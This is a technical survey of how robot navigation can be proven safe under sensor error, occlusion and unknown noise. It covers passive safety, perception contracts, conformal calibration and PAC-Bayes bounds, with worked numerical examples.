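Ayton and Williams question whether the risk limit should be fixed. They describe an underwater vehicle collecting samples in the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa. The vehicle stays away from obstacles under a low limit, even if the most interesting samples are next to them, but under a high limit it goes close to obstacles for samples that are barely better. Their planner therefore allows more risk as the expected reward increases, but by less and less.

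Another way to make behaviour consistent is to give risk a fixed weight. Huang and colleagues' planner multiplies the collision probability by a weight λ, adds the result to the objective it minimizes, and searches for a λ that keeps the plan within the risk limit. If λ instead stayed the same for the robot's whole life, the robot would always make the same decision in the same situation. However, its total risk would then depend on how many dangerous situations it met, so no limit could be proved in advance.

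## Safety against worst-case sensor error and unseen space

Every guarantee so far allows a small risk and needs a probability for each sensor error. A designer can instead assume a bound on the error, such as 10 cm, and prove that the robot cannot collide for any error within that bound.

If the assumption holds, the collision probability is zero under every sequence of observations. The robot then has no risk budget to use up, and replanning adds no risk. Correlated errors don't matter either, so a constant 4 cm bias like the D435 camera's is harmless inside a 10 cm bound. If the assumption might fail, then

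$$P(\text{collision}) \le P(\text{the error exceeds the bound at least once in the run})$$

This turns the proof back into a probabilistic one, provided someone can put a number on the right-hand side.

At the 2011 Robotics: Science and Systems workshop *Guaranteeing Motion Safety for Robots*, Taeubig described a program that computes how much space a moving vehicle must keep clear. The project formally verified the program and used the proof as a main part of its case for certification under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508.

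### States from which no manoeuvre helps

Fraichard and Asama (2003), in *A step towards safer robots?*, call a state an inevitable collision state if the robot will eventually collide with an obstacle whatever it does from there. The robot may still be clear of every obstacle in such a state. LaValle's *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle 2 m from a large wall and heading towards it at 100 km/h. If the vehicle can only brake, at a rate $b$, it needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop from speed $v$, so a collision is inevitable if the wall is any closer. The stopping distance is about 48 m at 100 km/h with a braking rate of 8 m/s². At walking pace it is a few centimetres or tens of centimetres, depending on the brakes.

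A safe robot must therefore avoid these states as well as the obstacles themselves. *A Short Paper About Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) checked navigation schemes used on real-world robots against three criteria for this kind of safety and found that every scheme violated at least one.

When obstacles move, whether a state is an inevitable collision state depends on how they will move. Absolute motion safety means that the robot never collides, whatever happens around it. (This is unrelated to the absolute safety of Axelrod and colleagues, which allows a risk of ε.) Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012) say in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* that a robot with a limited field of view generally can't guarantee absolute motion safety in an unknown environment with moving objects.

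No policy can be sure of avoiding all inevitable collision states, because any state of the robot, including standing still, might be one. An object faster than the robot may be just outside its view and heading straight for it, and nothing the robot has observed rules this out. If the object is there, the robot cannot avoid a collision.

At the Robotics: Science and Systems workshop, L'Espérance, Kazemi and Gupta presented a method for finding places on a map that they call possibly inevitable collision configurations. Blocked views create these even where the robot is not trapped, and the talk also covered the implications for building design. *Motion Safety with People* (Fraichard, 2015) presents the remaining choice as one between minimising risk and guaranteeing a weaker kind of safety.

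### Passive safety and its variants

Bouraine and colleagues settle for passive safety, which means that if a collision happens, the robot is at rest. The robot then only has to avoid *braking* inevitable collision states, from which it can't stop before colliding. At each step, their navigation scheme, PassAvoid, chooses a command that keeps the robot out of these states. Such a command always exists because a robot outside these states can, by definition, still brake in time. Huang and colleagues' risk budget also relies on an emergency stop, but their stop may fail with some probability.

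*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes four guarantees and proves them with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. The proofs cover the robot's software and its physical motion together, and hold for all values of speed, braking and delay.

| Guarantee | What the robot ensures | What it assumes about obstacles |
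|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches an obstacle | They never move |
| Passive safety | It never touches an obstacle while moving | A known top speed |
| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves obstacles enough room to stop | Also a known reaction time and minimum braking |
| Passive orientation safety | It avoids obstacles in view while moving, and can stop within the area in view | A known top speed; obstacles out of view must avoid the robot |

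Passive friendly safety is stronger than passive safety. Passive orientation safety is weaker than both, since it does not hold the robot responsible when something hits it from outside its view. Mitsch and colleagues intend passive orientation safety for structured places such as roads with lanes, where others can easily tell where the robot is going and what it can observe.

### A blind corner in numbers

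Suppose a robot in the storage hall drives at speed $v$ towards the end of a tall shelf, and a person may step out from behind it at speed $V$. The robot needs a time $t_r$ to react, brakes at a rate $b$, and knows its own position to within $e_{\max}$. If it keeps a constant speed until it brakes, the passive safety condition by Mitsch and colleagues requires a distance to the nearest hidden space of more than

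$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b} + V\left(t_r + \frac{v}{b}\right) + e_{\max}$$

A robot moving at 2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.25 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², travels 0.5 m before it reacts and 1 m while braking. In those 1.25 seconds, a person walking toward it at up to 1.6 m/s covers up to 2 m. Adding a position error of up to 10 cm brings the total to 3.6 m, more than half of it due to the person.

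As the robot gets closer to the corner, it has to slow down:

| Distance to hidden space | Top speed if hidden objects stand still | Top speed if a person may step out |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 m | 3.3 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 2 m | 2.3 m/s | 1.1 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.9 m/s | 0 |

The middle column also applies under passive orientation safety, which makes the hidden person responsible for avoiding the robot. In the last column, the robot treats the hidden space as full of people about to step out. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) describes several planners for cars that do this by placing imaginary "phantom" objects in the areas the car can't observe.

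A robot whose path passes 50 cm from the corner can't get round it under this rule. If it swings out to 1 m, it can pass at 0.4 m/s, and it also sees behind the shelf sooner.

Passive friendly safety requires even more room. If the person needs half a second to notice the robot and then slows down at 2 m/s², the robot has to leave another 1.44 m. This brings the total to just over 5 m for a robot moving at 2 m/s.

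### Barrier functions that allow for measurement error

*Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) points out that classical barrier functions implicitly assume full perception of the environment. Belief barrier functions use probabilities to handle uncertainty. Dean, Taylor and colleagues instead use an error bound in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020).

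Without error, the filter requires the safety margin $h$ to satisfy $dh/dt \ge -\alpha(h)$, where α is an increasing function such as $\alpha(h) = h$. The rate $dh/dt$ has two parts. One, written $L_f h$, is how fast the margin changes by itself, and the other, $L_g h\,u$, is the effect of the command $u$. The robot can evaluate both only at its estimated state $\hat x$, which may be up to $e_{\max}$ from the true one. Dean and colleagues therefore require

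$$L_f h(\hat x) + L_g h(\hat x)\,u - e_{\max}\big(\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \ell_3 \lVert u \rVert\big) \ge -\alpha(h(\hat x))$$

The constants $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_3$ bound how fast $L_f h$, $\alpha(h)$ and $L_g h$ change with the state. The subtracted term therefore bounds the effect of the error, so any command that satisfies the inequality is also safe at the true state.

For the drone approaching a wall at $x = 2$ m, with $h(x) = 2 - x$ and the command equal to its velocity, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_3$ are zero and $\ell_2$ is one, so the inequality becomes $u \le h(\hat x) - e_{\max}$. With an error of up to 10 cm, a drone that estimates it is 1 m from the wall may approach at up to 0.9 m/s instead of 1 m/s, as if the wall were 10 cm nearer. On more complicated machines, the effect of a command depends on the state, so the $\lVert u \rVert$ term also tightens the inequality as commands get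 stronger.

Dean and colleagues tested this on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled robot that has to balance. In one run, the measured tilt was wrong by a constant 0.2, which is about 11 degrees if the unit is radians. The robot left its safe set under the ordinary filter but stayed inside it under the robust one. The outcome was the same in a second run, where software trained on 800 camera images estimated the tilt and position. However, the largest error in the robust filter's run was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 that the filter allowed for, so the theorem didn't strictly cover that run.

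The method can handle inaccurate measurements but not missing ones, because the theorem also assumes that each measurement determines the state uniquely. This assumption fails at the blind corner, where the camera image of a shelf is the same whether or not someone is standing behind it.

### Perception contracts

The bound $e_{\max}$ has to come from somewhere, and most software that finds cars and people in images has no error specification. A perception contract supplies one. As Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it, a contract assigns to each true state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of acceptable outputs and must satisfy two conditions:

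- Conformance: in every state and all the environmental conditions covered, the software's output is in $M(x)$.
- Correctness: with any output in $M(x)$, the controller keeps the robot inside its safe region.

The second condition is established by proof, the first by testing. The acceptable error can also vary with the state. At 2 m/s, the robot at the blind corner has to start reacting when a person is 3.5 m away, ignoring the position error. If it reacts as soon as the measured distance falls to 4 m, the measurement must be no more than 50 cm too long when the person is actually 3.5 m away. When the person is 10 m away, an error of several metres is harmless.

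*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds contracts for an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. Its algorithm also finds conditions, such as a low sun, that may break the safety proof.

A robot in operation doesn't know its true state, so it can't look up $M(x)$. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) instead maps a measured value to a bound on its error. Miao and colleagues similarly estimate, for each output, the set of states that could have produced it, and then control a car as if it were in the riskiest of them. The car stays safe if the set always contains the true state and if a command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

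Miao and colleagues tested this correction in simulation on a car that keeps its lane and follows another car, with three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 combinations were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the real perception software. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and trips took 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the remaining 12 failures to broken conformance, as the true state was sometimes outside the estimated set. This happened with almost 9% of outputs on test data.

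With the same perception software and the correction applied, one controller was safe in all 15 bad-weather cases and another in only 6, a difference the paper doesn't discuss. A contract that holds only most of the time gives no guarantee, and how much safety remains seems to depend heavily on the controller.

### Safe sets that change with each observation

A barrier function for a known wall can be computed in advance, but a robot in an unknown building needs a new one whenever its sensors reveal something. Derajić's doctoral dissertation, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), studies safety functions $\phi(x, o)$ that depend on both the state $x$ and the latest observation $o$.

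The ideal function is positive wherever the robot can still avoid a collision. For a robot at distance $d$ from a wall, approaching at speed $v$ with maximum braking deceleration $b$, the function is $d - v^2/2b$. For general scenes, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the function by working backwards from the obstacles, but this takes seconds to minutes and must be repeated for every new observation. Derajić trains neural networks on precomputed solutions so that the robot can get an approximate function immediately.

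The networks learn only what to subtract from the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the design prevents this correction from being negative. So the robot never counts a position inside an observed obstacle as safe, however bad the network is. But if the network underestimates the braking distance, the robot may count an inevitable collision state as safe. Derajić says that good collision avoidance in experiments doesn't replace a formal certificate.

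Even a perfect function leaves a problem. Its value changes for two reasons:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = \nabla_x \phi \cdot \dot x + \nabla_o \phi \cdot \dot o$$

The first term comes from the robot's motion and the second from changes in what it observes. A motion model can supply $\dot o$ for a person in view. But when someone steps out from behind a shelf, the observation jumps, so $\dot o$ doesn't exist and the filter's inequality can't guarantee safety at that instant.

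Derajić therefore adds two conditions. The first, sensing adequacy, requires that the robot never be in a state from which it could no longer avoid obstacles it hasn't yet observed. This generalizes the blind-corner rule and depends on the sensor's range and the robot's speed. The second requires the robot to be inside the new safe set after each update, which sensing adequacy doesn't ensure. For example, if a robot can avoid a known crate only by swerving right and a newly revealed one only by swerving left, it can't avoid both.

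The dissertation assumes that the sensing is adequate. Proving this would require limits on what may be hidden and how fast it can move, which are the same assumptions that passive safety relies on.

### Errors that no bound covers

Gaussian noise has no largest value, so any bound on it will sometimes fail, and the size of the bound determines how often. At 30 readings a second, a bound of three standard deviations, or 36 cm for the D455 camera at 4 m, fails about five times a minute. A bound of five standard deviations, or 60 cm, fails about once in 16 hours, if the noise is still Gaussian that far out. But the gap between the crates leaves the robot only 20 cm on either side, so it is too narrow under either bound.

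Mitsch and colleagues say that their proofs need errors clipped to a guaranteed interval, and that a probabilistic bound gives only a probability of safety. They suggest, for example, using two standard deviations of the obstacles' speeds to set the maximum obstacle speed. If speeds are Gaussian and the maximum is two standard deviations above the mean, about 2% of people walk faster than that, so a robot that meets 100 people a day will meet about two of them a day on average.

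Missed detections are worse than small errors because they leave the robot with no measured distance to which it could add a margin. Miao and colleagues show a simulated scene in bad weather where the software fails to detect a vehicle. A contract could cover such a miss only by counting "no vehicle" as a possible output when a vehicle is directly ahead. The riskiest state consistent with any "no vehicle" output would then be an imminent crash, so the car could never drive. Probabilistic methods also fail to cover missed detections unless the belief includes undetected obstacles, but they can assign a rare miss a low probability.

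Large bounds can also stop a robot without any missed detections. Mitsch and colleagues calculate how fast a robot can pass through a door with 25 cm of clearance. If it accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and reacts within 0.05 seconds, it can drive at 0.61 m/s when nothing else moves, but only at 0.12 m/s when obstacles may move at 1 m/s. A robot with twice the acceleration and braking but a reaction time of 0.1 seconds can't go through at all if obstacles may move at 2 m/s. (The paper's table of minimum distances for passive safety repeats the values for static safety. For the first robot at 1 m/s it lists 0.61 m, where the formula gives 1.70 m.)

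### Detecting and blaming a broken assumption

Defenders of worst-case proofs can reply that a violated bound is at least unambiguous. If a robot with a proven 0.1% risk has one collision, the collision doesn't show whether the proof was wrong or the robot was unlucky. If a passively safe robot hits someone while moving, one of a few assumptions must have been false: the person moved faster than assumed, the brakes were weaker, the reaction was slower or the position error was larger. Under a contract, the supplier of the perception software is also responsible for conformance, and the designer of the controller for correctness. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules, applies the idea of blame to cars.

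The robot can check some of these assumptions as it drives. Mitsch and colleagues derive a monitor from the proof to compare each new set of measurements with what the model allows. If an obstacle moves faster than assumed, for instance, the monitor triggers a fail-safe action such as braking. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) argues that systems with learned perception need such monitors because testing before use is often not enough.

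The reply is more useful for assigning blame after a collision than for preventing one. At the blind corner, a robot whose brakes are half as strong as assumed needs another metre and another second to stop, during which the person covers another 1.6 m. The robot is therefore 2.6 m short, and this becomes apparent only when it brakes. Sensor errors are even harder to detect because the monitor relies on the same sensors. It can detect a position that jumps by a metre, but a constant bias looks normal, and a person the sensors miss leaves no data to check. Detecting those errors requires a second, independent sensor.

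### Struck while standing still

Passive safety requires only that the robot has stopped by the time any collision happens. It doesn't limit how often others hit the robot, how fast they are going or how badly they are hurt. A robot that stops in front of a forklift is passively safe even if the forklift can't stop in time. Mitsch and colleagues write that passive safety lets a robot "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places", and *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* calls it a weak guarantee for cars for the same reason.

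If everything that moves is passively safe, there are no collisions, because nothing hits anything while moving. That can't be assumed among people and ordinary vehicles. Passive friendly safety helps only when drivers notice the robot and brake. Passive safety also doesn't limit how often other vehicles hit the robot, as long as it has stopped before each collision.

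## Guarantees calibrated on data when the noise is unknown

A worst-case proof requires a bound on the sensor's error, and computing a belief requires the error's whole distribution. For a neural network that finds obstacles in camera images, usually nobody knows either. Engineers can still run the network on scenes where they know the right answer, measure its errors, and use them to set a safety margin. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic, but its probability has a different meaning from the one in a belief.

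### Credible sets and confidence sets

A 99% Bayesian credible set contains the unknown quantity with 99% probability, given the actual observation and a prior (the belief held before observing). If the robot repeatedly measured the same obstacle and built a 99% frequentist confidence set each time, 99% of those sets would contain the obstacle. This procedure needs no prior, because the obstacle is fixed and only the readings vary.

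Axelrod and colleagues point out that a shadow can be built from either a credible set or a confidence set and keeps that set's guarantee. A shadow built from a credible set contains this particular obstacle with 99% probability, provided the prior is right. With confidence sets, 99% of the shadows built from repeated measurements contain the obstacle, wherever it is.

Suppose the front face of a crate in the storage hall is on average 4 m away, with a standard deviation of 12 cm, and the camera's unbiased reading also has a standard deviation of 12 cm. The robot needs a line that the face has only a 1% probability of crossing. If it uses the prior, its estimate is halfway between 4 m and the reading, and it needs a margin of 20 cm from that estimate. Without the prior, it needs a margin of 28 cm from the reading.

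If someone pushes one crate 30 cm towards the robot, the prior shifts the estimate 15 cm too far back on average. The Bayesian line then fails in 21% of measurements of this crate, while the frequentist line fails in 1%, as it does for every crate. Over all crates, the Bayesian line also fails in only 1% of cases, with a smaller margin than the frequentist line, because few crates are this far out of place.

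The choice also matters when a planner divides its risk limit after looking at the data, as the search for the best shadows does. Dividing it afterward is harmless if the prior is correct. But suppose a hall has ten gaps that are all too narrow, each with a 1% chance of looking passable because of a bad reading. A robot that uses its whole 1% limit on whichever gap looks widest will drive into one about 10% of the time. To keep a frequentist guarantee, it has to divide the limit before it looks at the data, as Korchi and Waga do with their grid cells.

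*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) studies "probability dilution", a problem for satellite operators in which worse tracking data, past a certain point, lower the computed probability of a collision. This happens because the probability distribution over the satellites' relative position spreads over such a large area that hardly any of it corresponds to a collision. If its standard deviation is ten times the satellites' combined radius, the computed probability can't exceed 0.5%, even when the best estimate is a direct hit. A NASA team treats anything above 0.044% as high risk. Once the standard deviation is more than about 34 times the combined radius, no encounter can reach that threshold, so even satellites on a real collision course would not be flagged.

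Balch and colleagues side with the frequentists. They recommend a manoeuvre whenever the uncertainty ellipsoids around the two satellites overlap, which limits the chance of missing a real collision course to a chosen level. A Bayesian can fairly reply that the low collision probability is right if the prior is correct, since most satellites with such imprecise tracks do miss each other, and that the ellipsoid rule will cause many unnecessary manoeuvres. For a robot, a collision probability computed from the belief may shrink as the data get worse, even though the shadow grows.

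### Conformal prediction with nine crates

An ordinary confidence set still requires a model of the noise. Conformal prediction replaces the model with a calibration set, a collection of cases where engineers know the truth. For a detector that draws a box around each crate, it works like this:

1. Choose a score that measures how wrong the detector was. Here the score is the distance by which its box must grow on every side to contain the whole crate.
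2. Compute the score for each crate in the calibration set. Suppose nine crates give scores of 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 11, 14 and 30 cm.
3. For $N$ crates and a risk limit ε, take the score with rank $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$, counting from the smallest and rounding up. For a 20% limit the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 14 cm.
4. In operation, grow every box by 14 cm.

The box for the next crate then contains it with a probability of at least 80%, provided the crate comes from the same source as the other nine. In that case, its score is equally likely to have any rank from one to ten. It exceeds the eighth calibration score only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2 in 10.

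The only assumption is exchangeability, meaning that every order of the ten crates was equally likely. The errors needn't be Gaussian or unbiased. The D435's constant bias, which made the earlier calculations wrong, doesn't invalidate this guarantee because the scores already include it. An inflated box is also a shadow, though its probability is an average over crates. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses the same procedure to inflate ellipsoids around obstacles and passes them to a barrier-function controller.

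Small risk limits need a lot of data. With nine crates, a 10% limit already requires the largest score, 30 cm. A 5% limit would require the tenth score, but there are only nine, so no finite margin is enough. For a risk limit of $\varepsilon$, the method needs at least $1/\varepsilon - 1$ cases, which is 99 for a 1% limit and 999,999 for the one-in-a-million limit Huang and colleagues used for their truck.

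The 80% is also an average over calibration sets. Engineers normally calibrate once and use the result for years, but in one calibration out of 20, nine crates give a margin that covers fewer than 57% of future crates. Engineers can guard against this by aiming for a lower failure rate than they promise. With 400 calibration cases, aiming for about 11% gives 99% confidence that the real failure rate is at most 15%.

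The method also works for predicting how people and vehicles will move. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, in which the score is the largest distance between a pedestrian's predicted and actual positions at any time during the run. If the calibrated radius is 50 cm and the limit is 10%, the pedestrian stays within 50 cm of the prediction for the whole run with at least 90% probability. A planner that keeps the robot more than 50 cm from the predicted positions therefore has a guarantee for the whole trajectory, without adding up risks over time steps.

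A single radius is larger than necessary for the early steps, because predictions are much more accurate half a second ahead than five seconds ahead. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) therefore divide each error by a typical error for that step before taking the largest, so the region can start small and grow. They also take the largest error over all the agents in a run, so the guarantee covers all agents at once.

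### One percent overall, nine percent in fog

Suppose a robot's detector fails in 9.1% of runs in fog and in 0.1% of runs in clear weather, and it is foggy 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is

$$0.1 \times 9.1\% + 0.9 \times 0.1\% = 1\%$$

A margin calibrated on a mixture of foggy and clear runs can satisfy a 1% limit in this way. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. Conditional coverage would require the limit to hold given what the robot observes, such as fog. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, warns that a conformal method may fail too often for one group of cases and be too cautious for another.

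The weakness is the same as that of average safety, but it can arise even when no planner trades risk on one kind of day against risk on another. A robot can be 91 times as likely to fail in fog as in clear weather. If its owner moves it to a harbour that is foggy half the time, its overall failure rate rises to 4.6%.

If there are only a few large groups, engineers can calibrate each one separately, so that in fog the robot uses a margin calibrated on foggy runs. For a 1% limit this requires at least 99 foggy runs, or about 990 runs in total if the engineers can't choose the weather and a tenth of runs are foggy. Adding separate margins for darkness, wet floors and crowds multiplies the number of groups, and some combinations will hardly ever occur in the data.

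At the limit, this would mean a separate guarantee for every possible camera image. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that such exact guarantees are impossible without assumptions about the distribution. A camera almost never produces the same image twice, so the calibration set has no examples of the exact image the robot currently sees. A method that assumes nothing about how errors vary between similar images must then allow for any possible error. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same impossibility by treating conformal prediction as a form of hypothesis testing.

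This is a serious limitation for robot safety, because no amount of calibration data can establish that a policy is safe without an assumption about how errors in one situation relate to errors in another.

Recent methods make such assumptions. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) uses camera images to identify where a robot's motion is hard to predict and where it is easy, with calibration data from environments that look similar. Rahaman and colleagues assume that the robot can measure a condition such as road visibility or traffic density. They train a generative model on data from various conditions, and the robot uses it to produce synthetic calibration data for the condition it has just measured, such as fog.

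Synthetic data never match real data exactly, so Rahaman and colleagues enlarge the margin to cover any real distribution within a chosen distance $r$ of the synthetic one. They report that their method stayed within the safety limit in a crowd simulator under several kinds of shift, with fewer violations than a planner calibrated once on fixed data. But engineers have to choose $r$, and the guarantee doesn't apply if real fog differs from synthetic fog by more than that.

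### When the robot's driving changes the data

Calibration itself can also break exchangeability by causing closed-loop distribution shift. Suppose engineers let a robot drive around with an uncalibrated detector, collect its images and calculate a margin from them. With the margin added, the robot takes wider turns and approaches chairs from angles that are missing from the calibration set, where the detector may be much worse.

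In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem by calibrating on whole rooms instead of images. A room's score is the smallest amount by which the detector's boxes must be inflated to contain every visible chair from all 2,000 sampled positions. Because the score depends on the worst position, it doesn't depend on the robot's route. In a new room of the same kind, the inflated boxes then contain every visible chair from all those positions at once, with the promised probability.

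If the boxes are correct from every position, so is their overlap, which means the robot can also rule out any place that was outside the boxes in at least one view. The region that may be occupied starts very large and shrinks as the robot moves. The planner keeps the robot out of inevitable collision states and treats hidden space as possibly occupied.

Dixit and colleagues calibrated the detector on 400 simulated rooms with one to five chairs each, for a promised safety rate of 85%. They then tested a four-legged robot in 30 real rooms and compared their method with conformal calibration that averaged over positions as well as rooms:

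| Calibration | Inflation | Rooms with a missed obstacle | Safe trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst position in each room | 73 cm | not all | 90% |
| Average over positions | 2 cm | all | 50% |

The comparison shows how misleading an average over positions can be. The evidence for the 85% itself is weaker, because with 27 safe trials out of 30, the true rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. The real rooms also contained four to eight chairs, more than most of the calibration rooms, so the two sets of rooms were not exchangeable and the theorem didn't strictly apply. The robot still did well, perhaps partly because of the large margin.

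In simulation, Dixit and colleagues also changed how strongly the planner preferred to head straight for the goal. With the averaged calibration, the share of runs with a missed obstacle rose from 54% to 64%, while collisions fell from 14% to 2%, although the paper's main text says that collisions increased. With the whole-room calibration, missed obstacles rose from 0% to 2% without any collisions. A missed obstacle causes a collision only if the robot drives to where it is, so a low collision rate with one planner is no evidence that the perception is good enough for another planner.

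The drawback is the size of the margin. If a robot added 73 cm to both crates in the storage hall, the 1 m gap between them would be closed, at least until the robot had looked from several positions. Better detectors reduce the margin, but training them uses data that calibration also needs. Dixit and colleagues had 400 rooms and got the smallest margin, 64 cm, by using half for training and half for calibration. With 300 for training and 100 for calibration, the margin rose to 93 cm and the robot reached its goal in 76% of runs instead of 94%. The method also assumes that the obstacles don't move.

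### Pedestrians who react to the car

Calibrating on whole rooms works because chairs don't respond to the robot. Pedestrians may step back, speed up or change their minds about crossing if a car gives them less room, and predictions calibrated on their old behaviour then become wrong. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this endogenous distribution shift, proposes recalibrating after every change of behaviour, and gives conditions under which the process converges.

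Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want each new policy to be safe before anyone has collected data on it. They start with a very large radius and run the car many times with the resulting policy. The calibrated radius $q$ from these runs is valid for the old policy. For the new one, they add a term for how much people could change their behaviour in response:

$$r_{\text{new}} \ge q + \beta\,\lVert \pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}} \rVert$$

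Here β bounds how far a pedestrian's path can shift for a given change in the car's commands. Since the new policy itself depends on the new radius, they also bound that dependence, and combine the two bounds into a single number κ. If the old radius $r$ was larger than $q$, the rule becomes

$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{q + \kappa r}{1 + \kappa}$$

In their test with six drones, the first radius was 8 m, the runs gave $q$ = 1.31 m, and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or 3.82 m. By the fifth update, the radius had fallen to about 1 m.

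The clearest results come from a simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. They ran it 1,000 times for each calibration, and the promise was that the pedestrian would stay within the radius in 90% of runs. When they calibrated once and kept the result, the pedestrian stayed within the radius in almost none of the runs. Recalibrating without the extra term also missed the target in the early rounds, but recalibrating with the term met it. Once the pedestrian leaves the radius, the proof no longer covers the run, though a collision doesn't necessarily follow.

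The drone test provides much less evidence about the repair. No drone collided under any of the methods, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute to the other drones being trained to avoid collisions. The theorem that the radius converges requires κ below one third, so it doesn't cover a κ of 0.6. They also calibrated a radius for each of the five other drones and used the largest, so that safety would hold for all five together. This guarantees 90% for each drone separately, but only 50% for all five by the union bound. Taking the largest error in each run before calibrating, as Rahaman and colleagues do, would have avoided this.

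The guarantee depends on β. For a simulated pedestrian, β follows from the simulation's equations, but for real people engineers have to estimate or assume it. Someone who panics and runs in front of the car may exceed any reasonable value.

### Correcting the margin as errors occur

Adaptive conformal prediction works without a bound on how people react. The robot increases its margin after each wrong prediction and reduces it slightly after each correct one, so the long-run share of errors settles at the target even if the data keep changing.

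The guarantee then holds only on average over time, as Rahaman and colleagues and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues both object. With a 1% error target, 10,000 predictions may include 100 errors, possibly all in a row. At ten predictions a second, the robot could be wrong for ten seconds straight, for instance while crossing a road in fog. The robot can also detect that its margin is too small only by making an error. This is acceptable if most errors are harmless near misses, but the first error may be a collision. An adaptive margin is more useful alongside another guarantee than in place of one.

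### Certifying a whole policy in new environments

Engineers can also run the complete policy in many example environments and count its collisions, instead of calibrating the perception. These runs capture how the robot's own motion affects its observations. However, engineers usually choose the policy because it did well in those same environments, so its collision rate there tends to be lower than in new ones.

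PAC-Bayes bounds correct for this. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, brought them to robot control. Before looking at any environments, the engineers choose a prior $P_0$, a probability distribution over policies. It doesn't have to be correct in the Bayesian sense. After training in $N$ environments they choose a new distribution $P$, and the robot draws its policy at random from $P$. With a confidence of at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training environments,

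$$C(P) \le \hat C(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $C$ is the expected collision rate in new environments and $\hat C$ is the rate in training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $P$ has moved from $P_0$. This penalty grows as training fits the policy more closely to the examples. With 1,000 environments and 99% confidence, the square root adds 6.6 percentage points even if $P$ equals $P_0$. A tighter form of the bound, which Majumdar and colleagues use for their final figures, gives a limit of 0.9% in that case if training had no collisions.

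In simulation, a wheeled robot drove at a constant 2.5 m/s through a field of 20 to 40 cylinders, using a depth sensor and a mixture of 50 simple steering rules. Majumdar and colleagues estimated the actual collision rate from 100,000 further environments:

| Training environments | Proven limit | Actual collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
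| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The bound is useful even with 100 environments, but more data mainly tighten the guarantee rather than improve the robot's performance. Another policy, trained for a small drone on 1,000 simulated environments, had a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights, which is consistent with the guarantee but would also be unsurprising if its true success rate were 75%.

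If engineers have enough environments to reserve some for testing, a separate test is simpler than PAC-Bayes and often gives a tighter bound. A finished policy that has no collisions in 1,000 new environments has a collision rate below 0.46% with 99% confidence. PAC-Bayes, however, lets engineers use the same environments for both training and the proof, which matters when each one is hard to produce.

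The guarantee is an average over environments, so it has the same weakness in fog as a conformal margin. It also assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review that covers recent use of these bounds for training and certification, stresses that they mean little unless the way the data were generated supports this assumption.

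Majumdar and colleagues also derive a version of the guarantee for environments whose distribution differs from the training distribution by at most a stated KL divergence. In their example, increasing the cylinders' average radius by 11 cm produced a divergence of 0.08. With 5,000 training environments, the proven limit on the collision rate was 19.7%, compared with 7.0% for a policy trained and used on the original cylinders. The actual collision rate among the larger cylinders was 8.2%. The researchers could calculate the divergence because they had chosen both distributions, but it is unknown for a robot going into real buildings.

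## What the guarantees amount to for autonomous cars

Axelrod and colleagues certified a collision risk of at most 0.26% for a path out of a box and at most 0.0022% for a winding path between obstacles. If these were the limits for a ten-mile car trip, a car whose risk reached the limit on every trip would have a collision about every 3,800 miles under the looser limit and about every 450,000 miles under the stricter one. A licensed American drives about 13,700 miles a year on average, based on totals from the National Safety Council. At that mileage, the car would have three or four collisions a year under the looser limit and one every 33 years under the stricter one.

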